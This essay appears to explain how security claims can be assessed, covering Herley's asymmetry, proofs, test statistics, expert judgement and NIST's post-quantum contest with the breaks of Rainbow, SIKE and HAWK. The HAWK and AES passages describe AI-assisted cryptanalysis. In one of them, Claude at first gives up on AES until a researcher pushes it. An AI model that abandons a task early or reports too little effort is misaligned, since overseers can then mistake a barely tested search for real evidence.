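# How anyone can know whether a security design will hold against a capable attacker

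## Why one attack can refute a security claim and no test can prove it

A security design is a plan for protecting something from attackers. It might protect a private message, the money behind a bank card, the votes in an election or the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Protection usually means that outsiders cannot read or change what they shouldn't, or stop other people from using the service. Engineers in other fields also build for bad conditions, but a storm does not change course in response to a stronger bridge. An attacker who is blocked in one place tries another, and needs only one way in.

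Any question about such a design involves four parties. The designer draws up the plan and claims that it will hold. Reviewers look for reasons to doubt the claim. The organisation under review or its regulator chooses or pays commissioned reviewers, while uncommissioned reviewers examine the design on their own initiative. An organisation may also ask a group, called a red team, to attack its system as a test. The evidence and argument that these people offer for believing the claim is its assurance. The decision-maker has to act on what they report. For example, a minister approves a voting system or sends it back, and a company releases an AI model or holds it. The attacker has no duty to report anything, and one who finds a flaw and keeps quiet can leave the other three parties believing for years that there is none.

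No design holds against everything, so a security claim means little without a threat model, which states what the design protects, from which attackers, and what those attackers can do. For example, a phone maker might claim that a thief who has the phone for a month, and who can try codes but cannot open the case, will not reach the photographs. A break is an attack that defeats the claim within its stated threat model, so a thief who guesses the code within the month has broken the design. A thief who watched the owner type the code has not broken it, even though he also gets the photographs, because the threat model did not include watching the owner. Many disputes over whether a system "failed" arise because designers use this distinction to deflect criticism or because critics ignore it.

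A threat model can also leave out an attack because nobody thought of it. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Marcel Böhme, 2024) gives the example of an image tool that Google shipped with Android in 2018. Users could crop a picture before sharing it, say to remove a credit card number. In 2023 researchers found that the tool only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left the data in the file. People recognized only in hindsight that deleting the cropped data was a security requirement.

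The hard cases involve a capable attacker, one with the skill, money and time to search for a weakness and adapt to the defence. The weakness can be in any of at least three layers: the design, which is the plan on paper; the implementation, which is the program or chip built from it; and the operation, which is how people run it day to day. A review of the design checks only the first. SHA-3, a method for turning any file into a short fingerprint that nobody should be able to forge, has an excellent reputation as a design, but Böhme recounts that its most widely used implementation had a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets a program write past the memory set aside for it. An attacker could use it to get round the fingerprint's protection and even run code on the victim's machine. In IEEE's interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*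 (2017), Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gives an example of failure in operation: perfect encryption between a customer and a bank is useless if a thief's program is already recording the customer's keystrokes.

### Herley's asymmetry

A system with no known hole may still have one. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from this widely accepted point and draws a conclusion that most people had missed.

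Suppose a bank account password counts as secure only if it will keep thieves out, and the owner can recognise a theft. A theft proves that the password was insecure, but no period without one can prove that it is secure, because a theft may still happen later. This reasoning applies beyond passwords, and to any definition of "secure" that refers to an open-ended future.

Suppose an expert announces that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure. Refuting this would take a secure password with seven characters or fewer, but nobody can show that any password is secure, so the claim can't be refuted. Herley mentions having used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim either, because it doesn't prove the password is secure.

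By contrast, a single successful attack can refute a claim that a measure is *enough*. If the expert had said that forty random characters are enough to defeat guessing, one successful guess would have proved the claim wrong. People therefore learn when a defence is insufficient, and they add another. New attacks, or merely imagined ones, can also persuade them to add defences, but no observation can show them that an existing defence is unnecessary.

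The more modest claim that a measure improves security can also be hard to refute. If a study finds no difference in thefts between people who change their passwords regularly and people who do not, defenders of the rule can give three explanations. The measure may be a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. The attackers may have taken an easier route this time. Or the attack may be so rare, hitting perhaps one user in a million each year, that a study would have to follow millions of people for several years to detect any effect. Any of these explanations may be correct, but together they protect the claim from every result. Herley's remedy is to make the defenders state beforehand the conditions under which the measure should produce a visible difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition, because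 defenders can always reply that the attackers so far lacked motivation. A threat model that includes capable attackers but not their budget has the same problem.

Mistaking a sufficient defence for a necessary one has practical consequences. A different password for every account is sufficient to stop a theft at one site from spreading to others. If people treat it as necessary, someone with 100 accounts and passwords of modest strength (40 random bits each) has to memorise 4,525 random bits: 4,000 for the passwords and about 525 to remember which goes with which account. Herley compares this to learning the first 1,362 places of pi. Organisations have the same problem on a larger scale. Dekker (2025), in *Uncertainty in Security*, an inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam, builds on Herley to explain why managers find it easy to add a security control and very hard to remove one,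 so overlapping controls of uncertain value accumulate.

As Herley says, the argument depends on the future being open-ended, so a designer can escape it by naming a date. Events can refute or confirm the claim "Nobody will break this cipher before 2040", but they can't confirm it until 2040, and the decision-maker has to choose now. Because the argument is about refutation, it also leaves room for better and worse grounds for belief. Herley allows that each case a claim of sufficiency survives corroborates it, and there is more reason to trust a cipher that strong teams have attacked for twenty years without breaking it than one published last week.

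In practice, bad security measures are sometimes dropped. Many organisations forced users to change their passwords on a schedule, assuming that an old password wouldn't help a thief guess the new one. Researchers eventually realised that this assumption could be tested, and found that they could easily guess many of the new passwords from the old. But by Herley's account in the IEEE interview, experts had gone on giving mistaken password advice for decades.

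### Proofs and counterexamples

Mathematics may be able to establish security where observation cannot. Cryptographers have long argued that no measurement shows an attack is infeasible, so one must build a mathematical model of the system and prove that no attack succeeds within it. Such a formal proof, usually checked by computer, shows that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions.

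Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, accept security proofs but reject the conclusion that they guarantee the security of real systems. A proof is about a mathematical object, and no theorem can establish that a real machine matches that object. That takes observation, and if the observation is less rigorous than the proof, the two together do not give a rigorous guarantee. Their example is SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers attacked a version of it that others had already proved secure. The mathematics was correct, but the proof ignored the fact that real implementations report different errors in different ways. By sending small pieces of encrypted text and watching how the receiving machine reacted, an attacker could recover the hidden message a little at a time.

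A proof, in their phrase, "concentrates doubt on the assumptions", which is very useful to a reviewer. For example, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open line, relies on a certain computation being hard. A reviewer who accepts the proof can set aside many other worries and ask whether that computation really is hard and whether the programmers implemented the method correctly. A proof about an operating system kernel, such as seL4's, narrows the reviewer's doubts in the same way, and it too depends on its assumptions.

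Herley's asymmetry separates two kinds of assumption. Some assumptions are about what attackers cannot do, such as carry out the hard computation, and a successful attack will expose the error if one of these is wrong. Others are about what attackers can do, such as get hold of a site's file of scrambled passwords. If attackers can't in fact do this, no event will ever reveal the mistake, and the defender will keep paying for unnecessary protection. A proof can therefore make a strong case that a design is sufficient against a given attacker, but it cannot show that the design had to be so elaborate.

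Böhme takes a different approach, drawn from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that even mathematical theorems develop through counterexamples. After someone finds a case that a proven result doesn't fit, mathematicians sharpen their definitions until the case no longer contradicts the result. Böhme wants security claims to develop in the same way. A team protects its software by some method, then looks for an attack that still works. When it finds one, it repairs the software, as everybody already does, but it also asks why the method missed the hole and changes the method to catch the most general version of the mistake. Then it repeats the process. Böhme would treat proofs the same way, using each successful attack to revise the assumptions, the specification or the proof tools.

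The assumptions behind a security proof are a good place to start looking for an attack. In a study Böhme cites, Bognar and colleagues examined two small processor designs meant to isolate sensitive code, both with proofs of security. They identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and showed how to exploit each one in an attack.

This account explains how confidence in a design can reasonably grow although no final proof is possible, which Herley's account leaves rather unclear. A claim that has been through many rounds has had its vague parts replaced with precise ones. But the rounds end when nobody finds another counterexample, and that may be because none is left or because nobody is trying very hard. Böhme sees this problem and treats security as partly a matter of incentive, since a system nobody wants to attack looks just like a secure one. The suggested remedy is to pay people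 to try. If a company offers a large reward for a working attack and no one collects, then probably nobody who would sell at that price has one. Such attacks already have market prices. In a study that covered 2016 to 2021, two brokers who buy undisclosed attacks were paying $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete and lasting takeover of an Android phone or an iPhone. A bank can learn something useful about ordinary thieves from such a price, but very little about a state that can pay more, or that employs its own researchers and has no wish to sell.

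### Three divided by *n*

The most common form of assurance is to test a system many times and report that nothing went wrong. Statisticians can say exactly how much evidence such a report provides.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its inputs, and a tester draws *n* inputs at random, each independently of the others. The chance that every test passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that could still plausibly produce a clean result, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

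*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* tests without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 3,000 such tests, it is below about one in a thousand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular serious complication in their own patients. The paper credits the rule to Hanley and gives it for samples larger than 30.

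The rule works very well for surgeons because the next patient comes from much the same population as the last, but an attacker does not draw inputs at random. Suppose a login program accepts any of 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a dishonest programmer has arranged for exactly one of them to open every account. A tester runs a billion random inputs and sees no failure. The rule correctly puts the failure rate below three in a billion, since the real rate is one in 18 billion billion. The tester had about a one in 18 billion chance of finding the bad input, but anyone who reads the program and spots it can get in on every attempt. Lowering the bound to the real failure rate by testing alone would take about 1.75 million years at a million tests a second.

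The statistics are correct, but they measure how often the system fails on inputs like the ones tested. The decision-maker wanted to know whether any input makes it fail and whether somebody could find that input. Real testers use more sophisticated methods, such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of machine-generated input and often steers towards parts of the code not yet tried. Even so, Böhme notes that years of fuzzing Suricata, a program that monitors networks for intruders, missed a one-line division by zero that an attacker could have used to disable it. A person found the bug by reading the code carefully.

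Testing with attackers instead of inputs leaves a similar uncertainty. Suppose fifty red teams attack a system and all fail. The same rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of such teams would succeed. But the rate could still be close to 6%, and if it were, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of fifty more equally good teams would get in. Even this assumes the favourable case, in which the teams work independently and real attackers are no better or more patient than the hired ones. Red teams are still worth having, mainly for the holes they find, but their failures are harder to interpret.

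### Judging experts one cannot check

Even the best reviewer would face these problems. A decision-maker usually isn't a reviewer, and so must also rely on people whose work they cannot assess.

Good security people habitually notice how someone could deliberately make a thing go wrong. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to mail to the company, which would then send the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card.

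In the 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky worries about how anyone without a security mindset could hire someone who has it. He borrows the investor Paul Graham's observation about product design that people with good taste can recognise it in others, but most chief executives lack it and so cannot tell whom to hire. A manager with no security skill may likewise hire someone who only talks fluently about risk, and never find out. The dialogue offers no measurements, and it treats the skill as something one either has or lacks, which seems too simple. The argument still holds if the skill comes in degrees, as long as judging an adviser takes some of the same skill.

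Buyers of security products are in the same position as that manager. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the late Ross Anderson of Cambridge argues that insecurity owes at least as much to bad incentives as to bad technology, and that one cause is that sellers know things buyers do not. *The Economics of Security* (2012), a set of notes on one of his talks, gives the standard illustration. A town has 100 used cars for sale, of which 50 are good and worth 2,000 each, and 50 are "lemons" worth 1,000 each. If buyers cannot tell them apart, they will offer at most the average, 1,500. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market, buyers realise that only lemons remain, and the price drops to 1,000. Careful work on encryption products does not pay for the same reason, because customers cannot see it.

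Not everybody accepts the comparison. *Market for lemons* supposes a seller who knows which cars are bad, but *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security know as little as their customers, so both sides trade in "silver bullets". The same post reports a survey in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. As the post concedes, this does not decide between the two views. It shows only that buyers are ignorant, which both views already assume. A decision-maker can try to use warranties or penalties to make sellers disclose what they know, but if sellers don't know the truth either, they will disclose only sincere mistakes, and somebody will have to investigate.

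The philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks a layperson can do better than guess, at least sometimes, and in *Experts* (2001) he lists five kinds of evidence they might use when two experts disagree.

A novice can first look at the experts' arguments. The novice cannot follow most of the premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some standing. Goldman regards this as a delicate sign, since a practised debater can give the same impression. The second kind of evidence is agreement from other experts, which depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If a security reviewer always passes a sound design and misses the flaw in a flawed one half the time, a pass is twice as likely when the design is sound, so it doubles the odds of soundness. A second reviewer of the same quality, whose misses are unrelated to the first's, doubles them again. But if the second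 reviewer learned the same attacks from the same teachers and misses exactly the same flaws, the second pass adds no evidence. Goldman proves that another expert's agreement counts only if, given what the first expert has said, that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Five reviewers' approvals may therefore be no stronger evidence than one, and to learn how much real reviewers overlap, one has to count what each of them found.

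Credentials, the third kind of evidence, are an indirect form of agreement, since they record that other experts once approved of this expert's training. The fourth kind is the expert's own interests. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. A decision-maker can usually find out who paid a reviewer, so this is one of the easier kinds of evidence to get. But having an interest doesn't prove that a reviewer is wrong, and uncommissioned reviewers have interests too, since finding a dramatic break can advance their careers.

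Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use any such list in the way Goldman hopes. For instance, to discount experts who merely echo one another, a novice must know how much reliance on colleagues is normal in that field, and only people in the field know that. Levy argues that the criteria help people extend trust from sources they already rightly trust to new ones, but do not help someone who has no trusted sources or trusts the wrong ones. This seems right about most public controversies. Security is an exception because Goldman's fifth kind of evidence, the track record, works unusually well in this field, though only in one direction.

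Goldman explains that track records can help novices identify experts because anyone can later check some claims that only an expert could assess at first. Only an astronomer can work out today that an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see whether it does. Similarly, only a mechanic may know which part of a car to replace, but a novice can see that the car runs afterwards. When somebody is repeatedly right about such things before the rest of us can see them, we have good reason to consider them an expert without becoming experts ourselves.

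A decision-maker can often verify that an attack works without understanding how. If a researcher takes the decision-maker's own locked phone and reads out the messages, anyone can see that its security has failed. Some attacks can't be demonstrated this way, such as a mathematical attack that would need a computer nobody has yet built, and for those the layperson must still ask experts. A researcher who has carried out several attacks has a record that a minister or a chief executive can check, though skill in attacking systems does not guarantee skill in building them.

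People can never directly observe that no attack on a design is possible. A cipher may have resisted every attack for ten years, or a foreign agency may have been secretly reading it all that time. In either case, its designer can show a decision-maker the same record.

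## Post-quantum encryption: a public competition to break the candidates

Cryptographers test a design by publishing it in full and asking everyone to attack it before anybody relies on it. The justification for letting real attackers see the design too dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist working in France, wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short secret that users can change at will, should need hiding. An army can replace a lost key the same day, but if its cipher depends on a secret machine, it may have to replace every machine it owns once the enemy learns how the machine works. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers always assume the attacker knows the design, so they give away little by letting friendly reviewers read it as well.

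Those reviewers matter because designers' confidence in their own work is weak evidence that it is secure. In a 1998 memo to amateur cipher designers, Schneier pointed out that even a beginner can create a cipher that they cannot break themselves. Someone who does not know about a kind of attack will not defend against it or think to try it. He advised newcomers to learn by breaking other people's ciphers, and everyone else to trust a new cipher only after other experts have tried for years to break it and failed.

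### How NIST ran the contest

Web browsers and messaging apps rely on encryption and on digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Most older methods depend on problems such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and a large enough quantum computer could solve those quickly. In 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, asked the world's cryptographers for "post-quantum" replacements, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. NIST also needed to regain trust, because many cryptographers suspected US intelligence of planting a back door in one of its earlier standards, Dual EC.

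Each team submitted a specification, working code and an estimate of how much computation an attack would take. NIST published everything, and anyone could post an attack to a public mailing list. *Update on the NIST standardization of Additional Signature Schemes* (Regenscheid, 2023) reports that NIST received 82 submissions, accepted 69 into the first round, kept 26 in 2019, named seven finalists and eight alternates in 2020, and chose four winners in July 2022. In August 2024 NIST published standards based on three of the winners: ML-KEM for encryption, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. In 2025 it added a second encryption scheme, HQC, which ended the process begun by the 2016 call.

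ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST wanted more variety in case someone found a general attack on lattice-based schemes, so it opened a separate call for signature schemes in 2022. It received 50 submissions, of which 40 met the entry requirements. Fourteen reached the second round, and nine reached the third in May 2026.

Researchers broke some candidates almost at once. In July 2023, *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Suhl, 2023) announced an attack on a scheme called EHTv3. The scheme's signatures were unevenly distributed, and anyone who collected 500,000 of them could work out an equivalent private key in about 122 hours on a single processor core. Other attacks only reduce the work needed to break a scheme. Cryptographers express that work as a power of two, so a drop from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁹⁹ halves it. In February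 2026, *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Le, Bros and colleagues, 2026) reported an attack that weakened eight of the eleven versions of a scheme called SNOVA, in one case reducing the work from 2³¹⁰ to about 2¹⁸¹. SNOVA still reached the third round, where teams may submit revised designs.

The contest therefore depends on researchers choosing to review the candidates without being commissioned. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) prompted a discussion of two schemes, one of them HAWK, with "relatively novel security assumptions". The cryptographer Daniel Apon replied that analysing them was up to the international research community, and that NIST would adjudicate.

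### Rainbow: a weekend on a laptop

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005, and by 2020 it was one of NIST's three signature finalists. In February 2022, *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022) showed how to recover a secret key in 53 hours on average.

In the version that Beullens broke, the public key is a list of 64 quadratic equations in 96 unknowns, over a number system with only 16 elements. Signing a message requires finding values for the unknowns that produce a prescribed set of results, which is normally very hard. The signer can do it because they know a hidden 32-dimensional space of inputs on which all 64 equations equal zero. An attacker who finds one nonzero member of that space can remove the outer layer of the scheme and quickly break what remains with a much older attack.

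Write *P* for the list of equations. Beullens picks an input *x* at random and considers

*D*(*y*) = *P*(*x* + *y*) − *P*(*x*) − *P*(*y*).

Although *P* is quadratic, *D* is linear in *y*, and linear equations are easy to solve. With a probability of about 1 in 15, some nonzero *y* in the hidden space satisfies *D*(*y*) = 0. The attacker assumes that such a *y* exists and uses these 64 linear equations to eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns. A laptop can solve the remaining quadratic system in three hours and 32 minutes. If the system has no solution, the attacker picks another *x* and tries again. The attack takes about 15 attempts on average, or 53 hours. It needs about 2⁶¹ operations, while the best earlier attack on this version needed about 2¹²³.

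The weekend figure applies to Rainbow's second-round version. The team had since enlarged the scheme, and Beullens estimated that breaking the smallest final version would take 256 times as much work, or about a year and a half on one laptop or a weekend on 256 laptops. NIST dropped Rainbow. A larger version could have resisted the attack, but IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* explains that it would have been less efficient than Oil and Vinegar, the simpler scheme from which Rainbow descends.

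A specialist in such schemes could probably have found this attack years earlier, because it didn't require a distant branch of mathematics. Beullens calls the starting point a "simple observation" and uses existing equation-solving software for the heavy computation. The paper's history of the subject suggests why nobody found it sooner. Researchers actively attacked Rainbow and its relatives in the early 2000s, but did little from 2008 until Rainbow entered the NIST contest. A series of better attacks followed, including an earlier one by Beullens that the Rainbow team argued was not serious enough to matter. Rainbow had survived for 17 years, but few people seem to have been trying hard to break it for about ten of them.

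### SIKE: a theorem from 1997

On 5 July 2022 NIST moved an encryption scheme called SIKE into a fourth round of study. On 30 July Castryck and Decru broke it (*An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, 2022). The first version of their program took 62 minutes on one processor core to break the smallest proposed version of SIKE, and a later version of the program took ten minutes. SIKE was based on SIDH, a method that dated from 2011 (Castryck and Decru, 2023, a talk with the same title).

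In SIDH, two people, Alice and Bob, each take a secret walk through a network of elliptic curves, which are curves whose points can be added together. Each announces where the walk ended and, so that they can arrive at a shared secret, where it carried certain points of the starting curve. Castryck and Decru's program exploits this extra information. It guesses a small part of Bob's walk and uses the revealed points to glue two elliptic curves into a single two-dimensional object. After a chain of further steps, this object splits back into two curves if the guess is right and almost certainly stays whole if it is wrong. The attacker can therefore check the walk piece by piece. A walk of 100 steps with three choices at each takes a few hundred checks instead of 3¹⁰⁰.

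The condition for splitting came from a theorem that Ernst Kani, a mathematician at Queen's University in Canada, published in 1997. According to Quanta Magazine's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022), Decru had been trying to extend SIDH, not break it. When the pair came across Kani's paper, they saw that the theorem applied almost directly, and they developed the attack in "one or two days".

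Specialists from a neighbouring field could clearly have helped here. Kani, whose work on such curves had nothing to do with cryptography, was surprised to hear of the attack. One of SIKE's designers was surprised that the two-dimensional objects could reveal anything about elliptic curves, but Kani said that using them this way had been the whole strategy of that research since the 1980s. Kani's theorem was 14 years old when SIDH appeared, so an expert who knew both subjects might have stopped the scheme at the start. SIKE's reviewers were skilled, but most had learned the same mathematics and so tended to miss the same things.

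Once the attack was public, others could check it for themselves. Someone using the name Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, reported it to NIST's mailing list, and 14 minutes later David Jao, a co-inventor of SIDH, called the result "legitimate". Two days after the paper appeared, Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, ran the attack program in front of an audience at MIT. In under five minutes it solved a puzzle for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. The unclaimed reward had been fair evidence that nobody had an attack to sell, but it could not show that two people using a relevant older paper were days away from finding one.

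### HAWK: 60 hours and $100,000

HAWK, a lattice signature scheme with short signatures and fast signing, appeared in December 2022. Its designers include some of the best-known attackers of lattice schemes. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had largely found. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

HAWK's secret key is a convenient description of a lattice, and its public key describes the same lattice in a way that hides the convenient one. The best earlier attack searched the lattice directly for short vectors, which takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis use a symmetry to make the search smaller. HAWK's arithmetic uses numbers built from a quantity ζ that equals 1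 when raised to a certain power. Replacing ζ with −ζ everywhere keeps every true equation true, much as swapping *i* and −*i* does in ordinary complex numbers. Claude used the swap of ζ and −ζ, whereas earlier attacks on schemes of this kind had used only the *i* and −*i* sort of swap.

The attack looks for *V* = *B*⁻¹τ(*B*), where *B* is the secret key and τ(*B*) is its swapped copy. *V* measures how the two differ. An attacker who doesn't know *B* cannot compute *V* directly, but *V* must satisfy certain equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The solutions to these equations form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and *V* is one of its shortest vectors. A method by Léo Ducas finds *V*, and one by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles turns *V* into a working key. For HAWK-512, one of the two versions meant for real use, the designers had expected that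 an attacker would have to solve short-vector problems in 452 dimensions, but the new attack needs only 257.

This lowers the estimated number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-512 key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, and a key for the larger HAWK-1024 from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². A billion computers that each did a billion operations a second would still need about ten million years for 2¹⁰⁸. That figure is cautious because it is based on steps that Straznickas and Weis can prove. Using the less strict methods of HAWK's designers, they estimate about 2⁸¹, which would take the same computers under a month. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target for attackers, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a drop from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, although the table in the technical paper gives 2⁶² instead of 2⁶⁴. The HAWK-256 attack is now practical, and takes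 about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server according to The Hacker News (2026).

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on how to organise the work. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One copy rejected the central idea as infeasible, a second found how to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

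Anthropic sent the result to HAWK's designers in June, and they reviewed it before publication. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company that followed the public mailing list, reports that an independent cryptographer confirmed the attack about five hours after the announcement, and that HAWK was withdrawn about 17 hours after the announcement. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but concluded that HAWK would then no longer be competitive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

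A human team had announced a more dramatic attack on HAWK a month earlier, but it failed. Cong Ling and three colleagues argued in June that an attacker could recover HAWK keys in a time that grows only moderately with their size, if four plausible but unproved assumptions held. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes a two-day effort to build the attack with the help of two commercial AI models. A crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of size 8, but in none of 51 trials at size 16. The problem was in the fourth assumption, and within a week of publication Ling's team had accepted that this assumption was not enough.

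Specialists seem to have come very close to finding the successful attack themselves. Ducas and Pulles, whose methods supply its second and third steps, both belong to the HAWK team. In 2025, Pulles and van Gent had shown that an unexpected symmetry in the lattice would weaken the key, but not how an attacker might find one. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), stresses that the attack extends well-known tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), which reached the archive two days after Anthropic's announcement, arrives at a weaker attack by another route. That attack would need 385 dimensions for HAWK-512. Qtonic Quantum also mentions an attack that another researcher had drafted in mid-July with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Someone else would probably have broken HAWK before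 long without Anthropic, and the break came soon after HAWK's promotion to the third round gave people more reason to study it.

### What years without a break are worth

Rainbow lasted 17 years, SIDH 11 and HAWK under four. These durations mean little by themselves, because a scheme's survival is evidence of its security only in proportion to the skilled effort people have put into attacking it.

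The 3/*n* rule makes this more precise if *n* counts person-years of skilled attack instead of tests. A scheme that has survived *n* of them could still break at an average rate of up to about 3/*n* per person-year, so one that has survived 30 may have a weakness that people would find, on average, after ten more. The number of calendar years does not enter into it. At a rate of λ, another *m* person-years bring a break with probability 1 − e^(−λ*m*), which could therefore be as high as

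1 − e^(−3*m*/*n*).

This is about 3% when *m* is a hundredth of *n*, and 95% when *m* equals *n*. Past survival is therefore a good guide to the near future as long as people add new effort slowly, but not if they spend as much in a single month as in all the time before it.

The calculation is too generous because it treats all effort as equal. The SIKE case suggests that a week of work by someone who knew Kani's theorem was worth more than years of work by people who didn't. A more basic problem is that hardly anyone knows *n*, because researchers publish successful attacks but seldom publish the months they spent on ideas that failed, or record how many hours they worked. In December 2025, NIST was still asking for more attempts to break the signature candidates (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). Green thinks too few people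 have ever worked on the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, even the old ones, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

AI can quickly add a great deal of effort to the search for attacks, and the first results suggest that it helps most against schemes people have studied least. Anthropic spent about as much on AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, as on HAWK. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers have studied weakened versions of it for over two decades. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its kind on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still far from practical. Against HAWK-512, the improvement was a factor of about four trillion. Green's alternative explanation is that designers make ciphers like AES deliberately messy, while public-key schemes need a tidy structure that an attacker may be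 able to exploit. But the model also did far better against LEA, a less studied cipher of the same general type as AES. The best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour. This favours the view that prior study explains the difference, but it isn't conclusive, because LEA is also a lighter design than AES.

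Saarinen's work on McEliece, an encryption scheme from 1978, shows how quickly a record of surviving attacks can lose its value. In 2023 and 2024, a research institute in the United Arab Emirates offered cash prizes for breaking a series of small McEliece puzzles, graded only by their resistance to crude search. The highest grade anyone had solved by the deadline was 83. In 2026 Saarinen used AI to extend a recent attack and solved a puzzle of grade 252 in just over six minutes on a laptop. The attack works only on puzzles of a particular shape, so it does not break the standard version of McEliece. Still, anyone who had taken the unclaimed prizes as a sign that those puzzles were hard would have been proved wrong within two years.

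The same tools could make a design's survival stronger evidence of its security. An AI lab can log exactly how much computing it used on an attack, which human researchers almost never do, and a design that withstands a long, well-documented search deserves some trust. But the lab has to publish its failures as well as its successes, and a failed attack is evidence only if the model really tried. In Anthropic's first attempts on AES, Claude gave up, saying there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher in existence. A researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new, and within about a week it had the improved attack. If Anthropic had published the first runs as evidence that AES is strong, readers would have counted computation that had barely tested the cipher.

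Checking claimed attacks may become a bigger bottleneck than finding them. The attacks on SIKE and HAWK-256 recover real keys, so anyone with the code can see that they work. Nobody can run the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in what the model had found in a week. Any claimed attack on full-strength ML-KEM would be similarly hard to check. The lattice problems behind ML-KEM have been studied much more than HAWK's, but mostly by people, and in November 2026 Anthropic published new AI results on lattices too.

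## Four claimed attacks on lattice encryption and how they were checked

Nobody can test a quantum attack on ML-KEM by running it, because today's quantum computers are far too small. Reviewers have to check the argument instead, and few people know enough about both lattices and quantum algorithms to do that well. Between April 2024 and November 2026, Yilei Chen, Ming-Xing Luo, Daniel Simon and Anthropic each announced a quantum attack on the mathematics behind lattice encryption. Other researchers found fatal mistakes in Chen's and Simon's within two weeks. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed or refuted Luo's. Anthropic's is correct but far too slow to threaten any key in use.

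All four attacks concern a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Someone picks a list of secret numbers and publishes many equations in them, such as 3*a* + 5*b* + 11*c* ≈ 9, using arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. If the equations were exact, school algebra would be enough to solve them. But each right-hand side is off by a small random amount, and when a solver combines equations, the errors grow until they hide the answer. Finding the secret amounts to finding the lattice point closest to a given point.

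ML-KEM saves space by giving the equations a structure. It arranges the secret numbers in blocks of 256, and a single row of 256 coefficients generates all the others in its block. Each new row is the previous one shifted by one place, with a change of sign where it wraps round. The number of blocks, called the rank, is two in the smallest version, ML-KEM-512, and four in the largest. The structure may also help an attacker. In June 2026, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein pointed out on the cr.yp.to blog that an efficient quantum attack already exists on a 2009 encryption system by Craig Gentry when that system uses the same structure with a single block, or rank one. In Bernstein's view, people who vouch only for schemes of rank two or more have narrowed their claim to exclude that attack.

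### Finding the step that fails

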